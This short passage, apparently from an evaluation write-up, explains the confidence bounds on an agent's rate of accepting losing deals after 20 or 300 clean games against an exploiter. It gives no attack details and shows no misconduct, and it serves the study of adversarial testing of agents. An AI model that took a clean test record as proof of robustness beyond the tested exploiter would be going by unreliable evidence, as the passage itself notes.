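The number of games limits what a clean record can show. If an agent accepts no losing deals in 20 independent games, its true rate of accepting them could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 clean games, the limit falls to about 1%, but only for the exploiter and instructions tested.
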